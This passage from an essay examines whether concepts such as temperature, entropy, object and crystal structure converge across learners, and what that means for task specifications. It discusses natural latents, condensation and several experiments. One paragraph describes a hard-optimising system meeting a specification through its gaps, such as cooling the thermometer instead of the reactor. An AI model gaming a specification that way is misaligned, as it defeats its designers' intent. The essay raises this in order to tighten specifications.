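*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, examined an earlier stage of this work, when the main theorems concerned infinite limits, such as the information about a system that remains available at unlimited distance. The critics objected that useful abstractions apply at finite distances. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing next to it, but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the error terms in the 2025 theorems largely answer this objection.

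Another of their objections still applies. Two particles might always be on the same side of some point. If the observables are the two positions, the side is redundant, since either position reveals it. But another description, also standard in physics, uses the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. No animal's senses deliver variables that each mix five distant patches of space. The critics were tentatively sceptical, because a centre of mass mixes distant particles and is still a reasonable variable. Locality probably settles how to divide up a gas or a photograph, but it helps less with a set of patient records or a database of alloys, where someone has to decide what counts as one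 observation.

Whether an everyday concept like "dog" meets the condition depends on which variables we choose. A single patch of fur doesn't determine that an animal is a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant over the parts of one animal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. They suggest instead comparing large random sets of dogs, perhaps 1,000 in each. Any such set gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, so those properties are approximately a natural latent between the sets. This seems right, but the latent describes dogs as a class, so a learner would still have to use it to decide whether a particular animal is a dog.

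Number is probably the most widely shared concept, but it doesn't easily fit the definition of a natural latent. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, none of them alone reveals that there are three things. Natural latents are therefore one kind of translatable concept, and a designer should not expect every convergent word to name one.

### Condensation, a rival theory

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also describes when two agents will arrive at the same latent variables. It begins with the problem of organising information so that answering questions requires retrieving as little of it as possible. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains this with an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook that has a matching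 tag. With one giant notebook, the clerk fetches more text than a small question needs, while a separate notebook for every question repeats whatever the answers have in common. The arrangement that minimises the total text fetched puts shared material in its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen at random from two on that topic (cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools). The three words contain 4 bits in total, 1 for the topic and 1 for each choice. If each word is stored in its own notebook, each notebook takes 2 bits, so answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits. Those two words contain only 3 bits between them, because the topic is stored in both notebooks. If the topic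 instead has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, every question requires reading exactly as many bits as its answer contains. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. If the topic notebook is tagged with only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to include the topic again, and the question about the first two words again requires reading 4 bits.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree. For any group of variables, all the notebooks tagged with at least that group in one condensation together determine the corresponding notebooks in the other. He also proved an approximate version. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that any natural latent gives a condensation with a single shared notebook, with up to twice the error, and that the agreement between natural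 latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

The more general theory has the advantage of allowing several levels. Gillen and Chiang give the example of data points in four clusters, which themselves form two groups. A natural latent over all the points captures only what all of them share. A condensation can have a separate latent for each cluster and each group, which is closer to how a vocabulary with both "animal" and "dog" works.

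But perfect condensations don't always exist, even approximately. One example is two fair coin tosses and a lamp that lights only when they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no pair has common information to store in a shared notebook. Yet any two determine the third, so together they contain only 2 bits, while three separate notebooks use 3. Demski also notes that the theory doesn't account for the amount of computation required, and that it is hard to justify the rules about questions and tags except by the results they produce.

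The choice of variables is a problem here too, and in one respect a worse one. Demski thinks the variables that a condensation starts from are best interpreted as "questions of interest to us". If so, two agents who condense well will agree only after settling which questions matter, and a designer's purposes would affect that choice. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) gives a milder example. In one version of the theory, which counts whole written bits, the bias of a coin appears as a latent only if someone first groups the flips into batches.

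Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for less artificial examples and weaker kinds of agreement. One case is a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by chance at each step. Two people could summarise the walk by recording its position at a few well-chosen times, but they might choose different times. Their variables then won't match one to one, though a few variables in one summary will nearly determine each variable in the other. A designer could use this weaker agreement, but a single word in the specification would correspond to a combination of variables in the machine.

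Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the theory to small language models by extracting candidate concepts from them and calculating how much storage each set would need. The scores were sensible. On artificial data with known concepts, the best extraction method achieved 86% of the possible saving in storage, but on random passages of web text, no method saved anything over storing each word separately. Kirchner didn't test whether two good sets of concepts agree, which is the claim that matters for translation.

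### What translation gives a designer

Suppose a designer and a machine predict some things equally well, and the designer's word names a natural latent over those things. If the latents in the machine's model fully explain how those things are related, then the model determines how the word applies. This result is strong because it assumes nothing else about the machine's makeup. But the designer still wouldn't know where in the machine to look for the concept, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

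The search could be very hard, because "is a function of" means only that some function exists. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. In principle, a machine could store the designer's concept in a form like this and still satisfy the theorem.

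The theorem also doesn't show that the machine uses the concept. The Bob who memorises X₁ can work out Alice's latent, but no separate part of his model corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons, both presented as intuitions, to expect real learners to have such a part. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending only the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs benefits from tracking whatever many of them agree on. Both reasons point to natural latents, but they depend on how learners are built and trained, which the theorem leaves out. Ziyin and Chuang's proof about a simple type of neural network shows how much training can matter. Most of the best solutions for these networks don't share representations, but the standard training method finds only those that do.

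The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is also awkward, since designers often want a machine because it will predict better than they do. A better predictor may find connections between X₁ and X₂ that the designer missed, and her latent then no longer explains everything the two observables share. Her latent can still be translated if either observable alone still determines its value, because any latent that fully explains the machine's predictions will then determine it too.

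Natural latents can also reflect human purposes. If X₁ and X₂ are two large samples of gardeners' habits, then what gardeners in general count as a weed could well be a natural latent between them. The theorem would guarantee that this concept can be translated, just as it does for a physical quantity.

The most serious limit for a task specification is that the errors are averages over the situations both agents expect. Carol's error is only 0.058 bits because nearly fair coins are rare among the coins she considers possible. If a system had a reason to make nearly fair coins, the median of one batch would provide almost no information about the next, and her figure would no longer apply. A system that optimises hard for a target changes which situations occur, so the designer needs the translation to hold in the situations the system could bring about.

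## Temperature and entropy as test cases

If any everyday word can be translated into the terms of a machine's model, "temperature" should be. It is the standard example of a natural latent, and it appears in many chemistry and engineering specifications. Entropy is closely related to temperature but fits much less well as an example.

### Why temperature looks convergent

If a hot brick touches a cold one inside an insulated box, energy flows from the hot brick to the cold one until both have the same temperature, though they may still differ in size, energy and material. To predict which way energy will flow between any two bodies, a learner needs only one number for each, its temperature.

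Thermodynamics derives this number from entropy. The entropy S of a body is k ln W, where W counts the microscopic arrangements compatible with the body's large-scale description and k is Boltzmann's constant. When all the arrangements are equally likely, this is the entropy of the coin examples in different units. Two bodies in contact end up sharing their energy in the way that makes their total entropy as large as possible. At that point, moving a little more energy would add as much entropy to one body as it removed from the other, so both have the same value of:

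1/T = ∂S/∂U

Here T is temperature, U is energy, and volume and composition are fixed. Until the two bodies reach the same temperature, moving a joule from the hot body to the cold one adds more entropy to the cold body than it removes from the hot one, so energy flows in that direction.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument that temperature is a natural latent in a gas that has reached equilibrium in a fixed container. Any chunk much larger than a molecule gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant across chunks. An estimate from the speeds of N molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)). A cubic micrometre of room air contains about 25 million molecules, which gives an error of about 0.05 K at 300 K. With 100 molecules, the error is about 24 K.

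Temperature must also account for everything that distant chunks have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect this because molecular motion is chaotic. Collisions scramble the details so thoroughly that a learner who knows the exact state of one chunk can infer nothing about a distant one beyond its temperature. This requires the learner to know already how much gas the container holds, since otherwise one chunk would also give information about the density of the others. The gas must also be in equilibrium. A room with a radiator on has no single temperature, because the air near the radiator is hotter.

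All this gives a learner good reason to use the concept, but it doesn't show that one would find it without help.

### A network that learned to put pictures in order

In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) trained a neural network on pictures of a simulated gas. The gas consisted of 500 to 2,000 discs that repelled each other in a flat, insulated box. In each run, a piston squeezed the box to half its width in steps and then pulled back, three times. At each pause, Kuroyanagi and Yuge saved five images in quick succession, which showed where the discs were and how they were moving. They made 448 runs with different numbers of discs, piston speeds and step lengths, and kept 56 for the final test.

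The network received two sets of images from the same run and had to determine which set came later. The training data contained no temperatures, energies or entropies. The piston passes through the same positions repeatedly, so its position doesn't show which set came later. But under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an insulated system never falls, so a learner that could work out the entropy could put the two sets in order.

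The network reduces each set of images to a single score and picks the set with the higher score as the later one. It was right 95.3% of the time on the test runs. To find out whether the score was an entropy, Kuroyanagi and Yuge compared its behaviour with the axioms from which Lieb and Yngvason derive thermodynamic entropy. The axioms concern which states of an insulated system can turn into which others. In the table, R² measures how closely two sets of scores agree, where 1 is perfect agreement.

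| Axiom | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state is equivalent to itself | Repeat a run with the same energy, volume and number of discs, but different starting positions | R² = 0.995 |
| The order survives combining systems | Join two half-boxes in one image | 99.95% agreement |
| The order survives shrinking systems | Blank out part of each image | 94.17% agreement |
| Splitting and rejoining a system changes nothing | Insert a wall, then remove it | R² = 0.995 for each step |
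| A speck of other matter doesn't affect the order | Embed a small piece of another state | Agreement approaches 100% as the piece shrinks |

A sixth axiom, transitivity, requires that if X can turn into Y and Y into Z, then X can turn into Z. Because the network ranks states by a single number, it would satisfy this axiom whatever it learned.

The comparison with a known formula is more impressive. For a gas like this one, textbook physics gives the entropy, up to a constant, as:

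S = N k ln[u(v − b)]

N is the number of discs, u is the energy per disc, v is the area per disc, and b is the area that each disc makes unavailable to the others. For each number of discs, the network's score was very nearly linear in S. The network had reduced more than 300,000 pixel values per input to a number that depended on just two large-scale properties of the gas. The slope of S with respect to total energy is k/u, so the temperature T is u/k. Given the energies, one could therefore recover the temperature from the network's scores, up to an unknown factor for each number of discs.

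This is good evidence that a learner can find entropy in raw microscopic data. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because Kuroyanagi and Yuge trained one kind of network on one kind of thin gas, far from condensing or freezing. They also chose a question that can be answered almost entirely from entropy. A network that had to predict the force on the piston might have kept a different summary.

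### What an observer can recover from scrambled sensors

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Blind Thermodynamic Ontology Discovery from Anonymous Experiments*, approached the problem from the other end, by asking how much of thermodynamics an observer could recover from instruments with no labels. Suppose a fluid has three extensive quantities, which double when the system doubles: energy, volume and amount of substance. Each has an intensive partner, which stays the same when the system doubles. Energy's partner is 1/T, and volume's is P/T, where P is pressure. Write x for the list of extensive quantities and λ for the list of their partners. The observer has six sensors, and each reports an unknown mixture of all six quantities:

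z = M_E x + M_I λ + b

M_E and M_I are unknown tables of mixing weights, and b is an unknown offset for each sensor.

Zhang and Xu show that watching the sensors, however long, is not enough to recover the thermodynamic structure, which makes this a laboratory case of Quine's problem. In one test, a false division of the readings into extensive and intensive parts was off by 77.9 degrees, yet it reproduced every reading almost to the limit of the computer's precision. They also trained an ordinary neural network that predicted very accurately (R² = 0.997) but recovered none of the structure.

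The observer has to intervene, and Zhang and Xu prove that four kinds of experiment are enough:

- Doubling the system separates extensive quantities from intensive ones. If z₂ is the reading after doubling, then z₂ − z equals M_E x, which contains only extensive quantities, and 2z − z₂ equals M_I λ + b, which contains only intensive ones and the offset.
- Putting two systems in contact shows which quantities are partners. If the boundary lets only energy through, the flow stops when 1/T is equal on both sides. The sensor at the boundary may have an unknown, uneven scale, but the way the quantities respond to one another is symmetric, and this fixes all the scales up to one common factor.
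- Taking the system slowly around a closed loop checks that a single entropy function explains all the readings. Such a function has to return to its starting value.
- Connecting the system to large reservoirs, such as a heat bath, shows which combinations of quantities the surroundings can control while the system remains stable.

Omitting any one of these leaves an ambiguity that the others can't remove. The range of conditions matters too. When Zhang and Xu used carbon dioxide data only from the curve where liquid and vapour coexist, the division into extensive and intensive quantities was off by about 51 degrees.

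These results don't conflict with Kuroyanagi and Yuge's, even though their network's only input was pictures. The pictures showed the discs directly, the training labels gave the pictures' order in time, and the researchers had already done the experiment by insulating the box and moving the piston.

With 0.3% noise in the sensors, Zhang and Xu's method recovered the structure of a simulated fluid and a simulated magnet in at least 97% of trials under ordinary conditions. They then scrambled published data on water, carbon dioxide, methane, nitrogen, ammonia and propane by computer and applied the method to the result. It accepted 567 of 600 genuine pairings of liquid and vapour in equilibrium and rejected 591 of 600 false ones. But they guaranteed that the sensors contained exactly the right quantities in a simple mixture, and the observer knew how to double a system. A learner that had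 to discover that these quantities were worth measuring would face a much harder problem.

### The choices that no experiment settles

Even an observer who does all four kinds of experiment can't recover one unique set of variables. Zhang and Xu prove that what remains open is exactly this:

(x, λ) ~ (A x, a A⁻ᵀ λ + β)

The symbol ~ means that none of the permitted experiments can tell the two descriptions apart.

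A is a choice of basis, that is, of which extensive quantities to track and in what units. Its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ, is the compensating change in their partners. If one observer measures volume in cubic metres and another in litres, the second observer's values for volume are 1,000 times as large and those for its partner are one-thousandth as large, so the products stay the same.

A change of basis can also mix quantities. In suitable units, one observer might track energy U and volume V while another tracks U and V + U. The second observer's intensive variables are then (1 − P)/T and P/T. Neither is a temperature, although their sum is 1/T. The two observers agree on the result of every experiment, but a designer would find no single variable for temperature in the second observer's model. The designer could still identify temperature by experiment, as the quantity that becomes equal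 when two bodies exchange only energy.

The number a, which must be positive, sets the scale. For example, a = 5/9 converts kelvins into degrees Rankine, a scale that also starts at absolute zero but uses degrees the size of Fahrenheit degrees.

The list β sets the zero of each intensive variable. The variable paired with energy is 1/T, so changing its zero shifts 1/T, whereas converting kelvin to Celsius shifts T. Adding 0.001 to 1/T turns 300 K and 600 K into about 231 and 375. The hotter body still has the higher number, but that number is no longer twice the other. An ideal heat engine would fix the zero, because its maximum efficiency depends on the ratio of the two temperatures, but it isn't among the four kinds of experiment.

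A machine that had learned all of this could therefore have the designer's concept of temperature and still be unable to interpret "300". The designer has to supply the scale and the zero, just as with "one metre".

### Jaynes's objection: which entropy?

A more serious problem for entropy is that it depends on what the experimenter chooses to observe and control. The physicist E. T. Jaynes raised this problem and, in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), credited the point to J. Willard Gibbs, who worked it out in the 1870s.

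Take one mole each of two gases at the same temperature and pressure, in equal volumes on either side of a partition. Remove the partition, and each gas spreads into twice its original volume. Doubling the volume of one mole raises its entropy by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. For both gases:

ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K

The rise in entropy doesn't depend on how different the gases are. But if the same gas is on both sides, the entropy doesn't rise, because putting the partition back restores the original state in every respect that anyone measures.

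Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, which behave identically except that one dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. Before the discovery, physicists assign no entropy to the mixing of argon with argon, and all their predictions are correct. Once they discover Whifnium, they can prepare each kind separately and assign 11.5 J/K to the same process, even if every atom follows the same path as before.

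A piston made of Whifnium lets one kind of argon through and is pushed along by the other, so it does useful work as the gases mix. With a second piston that lets only the other kind through, the total work is T ΔS, where ΔS is the new entropy figure. At 300 K, this is about 3,460 joules. To someone who doesn't know there are two kinds of argon, the apparatus seems to turn heat entirely into work and leave the argon unchanged, which the second law forbids. Jaynes concludes that the law should be limited to the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower entropy by manipulating the variables that define it.

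Quantum mechanics does not settle the matter, although textbooks usually resolve the paradox by using it to establish which particles are truly identical. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) points out that statistical mechanics also applies where quantum effects are negligible and experimenters can tell the particles apart. Quantum mechanics also doesn't help with Jaynes's example, because his two kinds of argon really are different, yet the physicists who ignore the difference still make correct predictions.

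This is a problem for convergence because two capable learners could disagree about the entropy of the same gas and both be right, if only one of them has data on a membrane that separates the two kinds.

### What is objective once the variables are fixed

Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic", but his example doesn't really support that word, because whether Whifnium lets a kind of argon through is a fact about Whifnium. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, argue that entropy is relative to the operations available, and that the agent carrying them out need not be human. They compare it to time in special relativity, where observers in relative motion measure different times between the same two events but agree about the time in any stated frame. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, likewise argue that the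 choice between "objective" and "subjective" is too coarse for thermodynamics.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, make the division of labour between observer and world more exact. An observer starts with some variables that are measurable and interesting, and tries to predict their future. Two histories of measurements count as the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

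P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

Grouping histories this way gives the coarsest set of states that still predicts the chosen variables as well as possible. The observer may have to drop a distinction that predicts nothing, or add a variable. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier, but an observer who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history. The observer is still free to choose the starting variables. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions." Once those variables are fixed, the physics of the system, not the observer's aims, determines the final states.

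Even then, the observers share the grouping into states but may label it differently. If two observers measure the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, one can complete the description with the gas's temperature and the other with the number of molecules. They end up with the same states, although only one of them measures temperature.

Shalizi and Moore's figures suggest why many learners would use variables such as temperature and entropy, even if nature has no preferred questions. For a cubic centimetre of argon measured every millisecond, they estimate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, help to predict what comes next. Specifying every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only about half of them help to predict even a nanosecond ahead. A learner with limited memory therefore has a strong reason to prefer the large-scale description. But this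 doesn't explain why the same few variables work for so many materials. Shalizi and Moore ask why temperature is useful for almost everything, and say that as far as they know, nobody has an answer.

So entropy is relative to a list of variables and operations, but it doesn't depend on anyone's interests in the way "weed" does. A designer can write the list in physical terms, such as "membranes that pass helium and block argon", and a machine can then work out the entropy without knowing why the list matters to anyone. The designer's interests affect which list goes into the specification, much as they affect which alloy property the designer asks for.

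In Jaynes's example, temperature depends less on the physicists' choices than entropy does. The two groups disagree about the entropy by 11.5 J/K, but this difference doesn't depend on the energy of the gas, so it disappears from ∂S/∂U. Both groups measure 300 K before and after mixing. Temperature can still depend on such choices, though. In a working fluorescent tube, the electrons are at roughly 10,000 K while the gas around them is barely warm, so the tube has no single temperature until someone says which particles to count.

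### What "at 300 kelvin" can assume

A designer who writes "at 300 kelvin" can safely assume that the number has a physical meaning. Since 2019, the International System of Units has defined the kelvin by fixing Boltzmann's constant, k, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The designer could therefore replace 300 K with the energy kT, about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This determines the temperature scale and its zero, which Zhang and Xu's observer could not recover.

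The designer can also assume that a capable model of heat and matter contains the information needed to apply the term "temperature" to a body in equilibrium. This assumption doesn't cover many of the systems designers care about, because they are not in equilibrium. In a reactor with a flame in it, the temperature varies from point to point, and close to the flame front the molecules may not have collided often enough for temperature to be defined.

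A system that searches hard for an easy way to meet a specification will find any gap in it. If the specification requires only that the reactor average 300 K, half the reactor can be at 250 K and the other half at 350 K. If it refers to the reading on a thermometer, the system can just cool the thermometer. A better version would require every cubic millimetre of the liquid to stay between 299 and 301 K throughout the reaction. The volume has to be large enough for these limits to make sense, because natural fluctuations in a cluster of 100 molecules would exceed them most of the time. The specification also needs to give the pressure and composition, because temperature alone doesn't determine the state of a mixture.

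A specification that asks for the entropy of neon also has to state whether its isotopes count as different gases. Neon from the air is about 90.5% neon-20, and nearly all the rest is neon-22. Counting the isotopes as different adds about 2.7 J/K to the entropy of each mole. Standard chemical tables leave this out, which is fine for nearly all chemistry but wrong for a plant that separates isotopes. Without that detail in the specification, a machine could correctly give the entropy with or without this amount.

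## Objects and structure as test cases

The other two standard examples of convergent abstractions are "object" and "structure", which seem even more basic than "temperature". But a specification that uses either word usually leaves out a number, which might be how hard a push an object has to survive in one piece, or how far the atoms in a structure can move before it counts as a different structure.

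### Why objects save so much description

Chemical bonds tie together almost all of an apple's roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, so the atoms move as a group. If the apple were perfectly rigid, the position of atom i at time t would be:

rᵢ(t) = R(t) + Q(t) sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the atom's fixed place within the apple, R(t) is the position of the apple's centre and Q(t) is the apple's orientation. R(t) and Q(t) take three numbers each. Recording N atoms at T moments takes 3NT numbers if the learner treats them separately, but only 3N + 6T if it treats them as one body. A learner that only has to predict where the apple will roll can also replace the 3N numbers with a rough shape.

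*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that even video compression software will converge on the concept of bodies in space. This prediction seems too strong. Standard video compression uses the fact that neighboring pixels often move together. It copies rectangular blocks of pixels from one frame to the next, shifting their position, but it doesn't have to work out where a cup ends and the table begins. A learner needs that boundary to predict what happens when something pushes the cup.

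### Infants, chicks and vision models

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found signs that infants divide up scenes this way long before they can talk. In a 1983 experiment, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants later looked longer at two short rods than at one whole rod, as though the separate pieces surprised them. When the rod stayed still, they showed no such preference.

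In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues found the opposite pattern in newborns, which suggests that the ability develops in the first few months. Researchers also disagreed about whether infants expect hidden objects to persist. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported that five-month-olds looked longer when a rotating screen seemed to swing through a box behind it. But in 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants looked longer at the full swing even with no box, perhaps because it involves more movement.

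Researchers can control everything a chick sees from birth. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that some chicks saw thousands of events in which hidden objects failed to persist, and no normal ones. They still behaved as if hidden objects persist, just like chicks raised with normal events. This is good evidence that chicks don't learn to expect persistence from experience, but it is weaker evidence of convergence, because it shows what evolution built into chicks rather than what a learner would find in data. Birds and humans also shared a common ancestor roughly 320 million years ago, and both may have inherited the expectation from it.

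Vision models have no such ancestry. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels to give consistent descriptions of altered views of the same picture. The model divides each picture into small patches. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge, from the model's internal values for two patches, whether both belong to the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time, while always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. The internal values also carried information that separates two cars of the same make and model. Removing the same-object information made the model worse at its training objective, so the model seems to use it.

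The result depends on how the model was trained, though. The classifier reached only 76.3% for MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches of an image. Because the classifier learned from human labels, it shows that the human category can be recovered from DINOv2, but not that DINOv2 would draw the same outlines unprompted. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the same-object signal in vision models extends only a limited distance across the image.

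Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, used a more physical test. They trained a model, SpelkeNet, on internet videos to predict how the parts of a scene will move. To find an object in a still picture, they give one spot an imaginary push and let the model predict how everything else moves. They repeat this with pushes f in different directions and calculate how closely each point u follows them:

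score(u) = average of f · d(u)

Here d(u) is the predicted displacement of the point. An automatic threshold then separates the points that move with the push from those that don't. SpelkeNet was trained without outlines, but on a test set of 500 images it did better than Segment Anything, which was trained on labelled outlines. Segment Anything often picks out logos and shadows, which can't move on their own.

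### How hard a push, and for how long?

If someone pushes a person's hand, the hand may move alone or the whole person may move with it. Venkatesh and colleagues accept both outcomes as physically valid, so the push doesn't determine a single object. They also removed kitchen sinks and traffic signs from their test images because these are immovable in practice, although a truck can move a traffic sign. An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022), defines an object as stuff that moves together under "everyday physical actions". In that definition, the possible pushes depend on what does the pushing, such as human hands or a robotic gripper, so an excavator would divide a street into different objects than hands would.

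A designer could make this explicit. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between parts i and j. The two parts belong to one body if

|Dᵢⱼ(after) − Dᵢⱼ(before)| ≤ δ

for every push up to force F that lasts up to time τ. For a cup on a table, the exact values of δ, F and τ hardly matter, because the bonds within the cup are so much stronger than the friction beneath it. A huge range of pushes will move the cup without breaking it. A glacier is different, since it is solid under a hiker's boot but flows downhill over the years.

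A heap of sand is still a heap after a breeze, but not after someone shovels it away. Its minimum size is unclear, because removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* argues that such puzzles disappear if we model what an observer perceives separately from when the observer reports that two things are indistinguishable. That may resolve the logical paradox, but a designer who uses the word "heap" in a task still has to choose a cut-off.

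Clouds and waves are harder to fit into the definition, because their parts don't stay with them. A lens-shaped cloud can hang over a mountain for hours while the wind blows through it, with droplets forming on one side and evaporating on the other. Its edge is wherever the density of droplets falls below some chosen level. An ocean wave can cross hundreds of kilometres while the water mostly stays behind, and two waves can pass through each other. Cohesion and solidity, two of Spelke's principles for objects, fail here. Tracking the wave is still useful to a learner, because its height, length and direction help predict what will happen at the beach.

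With colonies, the push test and biology can give different counts. Pushing one ant doesn't move the rest of the nest. A Portuguese man o' war moves as one body, but biologists describe it as a colony of many individual animals. Someone predicting where it will drift needs to treat it as one object, but studying how it grows requires treating it as many.

Identity over time also depends on what we want to predict. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks one at a time, and then someone builds another ship from the old planks. We should follow the ship with the continuous path to predict which one will be at the dock tomorrow, but follow the planks to predict which one has woodworm. Living bodies exchange their matter all the time, so a vet follows the cat, while a chemist with a radioactive tracer follows the atoms. Once we specify what to predict, physics determines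 what to follow, much as it determined entropy once we had listed the variables.

### Bodies and chairs

The push test can pick out a chair as easily as a rock, but it can't show that the object is a chair. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* groups chairs with apples as things that aliens would probably need Earth or human data to learn about. But a biologist can identify an apple by its genome, and a chair has nothing equivalent. A level tree stump may count as a seat in a garden where people sit on it, and as the remains of a felled tree in a garden where they don't.

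A designer could replace the word "chair" with a description, such as "a rigid, level surface 40 to 50 cm above the floor that supports 150 kg". A machine could apply this description using only physics. But the description includes sturdy coffee tables and excludes beanbags, and its numbers come from human leg length and body weight. Even the boundary of a chair can depend on use. The chair's owner counts a loose cushion as part of it, although the cushion is a separate object under the push test.

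### Structure in mathematics

In mathematics, "same structure" has an exact meaning. Two systems are isomorphic if their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the relations between them. For example, take the numbers 0 to 3 with addition that wraps around, so that 3 + 2 = 1. Match each number n to a rotation of a square by 90n degrees. Adding two numbers then always corresponds to doing one rotation after the other:

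f(a + b) = f(a) ∘ f(b)

A rectangle that isn't a square also has four symmetries: leaving it alone, turning it by 180 degrees, flipping it left to right, and flipping it top to bottom. But these aren't isomorphic to the rotations of the square, because doing any of the rectangle's symmetries twice puts every corner back where it started, while turning the square by 90 degrees twice doesn't.

This kind of sameness is exact, so any learner that applies the definition correctly will get the same answer. But someone has to specify which relations must match. If only the number of elements matters, the two sets of symmetries have the same structure.

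### Crystals and the tolerance for symmetry

A crystal's space group is the set of all movements, such as shifts, rotations and reflections, that leave its repeating pattern unchanged. There are 230 types of space group, or 219 if mirror-image types count as the same. This classification should be about as convergent as arithmetic. The meaning of "crystal" is less fixed. *Quasicrystals* recounts that the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition to cover ordered solids that never exactly repeat. The new working definition was any solid with "an essentially discrete diffraction diagram". This is a convention, but a machine could apply it using only physics.

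Real atoms vibrate and measurements contain errors, so software can't require a perfect match. It applies a candidate movement to the recorded atoms and checks whether each one lands within a distance ε of an atom in the original pattern. *AFLOW-SYM* (Hicks, Oses and colleagues, 2018) shows how the result for one record of silver bromide depends on ε, measured in ångströms (1 Å is 10⁻¹⁰ metres).

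| Tolerance ε | Symmetry of the crystal |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.041 Å | Monoclinic (space group 11) |
| 0.041 to 0.164 Å | Orthorhombic (space group 59) |
| 0.164 to 0.246 Å | No consistent space group |
| 0.246 to 0.670 Å | Rhombohedral (space group 166) |
| 0.670 to 1 Å | Face-centred cubic (space group 225) |

The program has a tight default tolerance of 1/100 of the distance between nearest atoms and a loose one of 1/10. Neighbouring atoms in silver bromide are a little under 3 Å apart, so these are about 0.03 and 0.3 Å. The program therefore classifies the crystal as monoclinic at the tight setting and rhombohedral at the loose one.

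Silver bromide may be an unusually sensitive case. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes*, sorted 4,050 crystals by their symmetry, the sites their atoms occupy and the ratio of their elements. Raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 Å reduced the number of types only from 1,550 to 1,544. They also labelled crystals by which of their atoms are neighbours. Doubling the tolerance for what counts as a neighbour changed the labels of 59% to 76% of the crystals, depending on the database, though the total number of labels changed only modestly. Some groups may only have been relabelled, and Hu and colleagues note that checking this would take a further comparison.

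A designer also has to say which features count. Diamond and boron arsenide have the same network of bonds only if we ignore which element each atom is. Zinc sulphide has two forms in which every atom has four neighbours in the same arrangement, but the layers stack differently. Such distinctions can matter a great deal. *The importance of definitions in crystallography* (Anosova et al., 2024) describes how manufacturers of the HIV drug ritonavir accidentally produced a crystal form with the same composition that dissolved less well, and many patients took it without knowing.

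Any tolerance above zero has another problem, which Kurlin (2026), in *Duplicate dilemma resolved in 2022 after being open at least since 1964*, compares to the paradox of the heap. If two crystals count as the same when no atom differs in position by more than 0.1 Å, crystal A can be the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C differ by 0.2 Å. A long enough chain would make all crystals the same. Kurlin would therefore call two crystals the same only if a rigid movement matches them exactly, and would otherwise measure the distance between them.

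By this standard, two real samples always differ at least slightly, so an exact match suggests that someone copied the data. Two published crystals supposedly contain different metals but have identical numbers almost to the last decimal place, and a journal has retracted one of the two papers. A designer who wants some tolerance can avoid the chain by naming a single reference crystal and a maximum distance from it. The right distance may vary even within one project. *Crystoria* (2026), a crystal dataset, uses a tolerance of 0.01 Å to find symmetries but a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 to decide whether two records describe the same crystal.

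### Protein folds and the 0.5 cut-off

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a compact shape. Its fold is the overall arrangement of its helices and strands and the order in which the chain connects them. Researchers often compare folds with the TM-score, which Zhang and Skolnick (2004) introduced in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*. A computer lays one protein over the other in the way that maximises:

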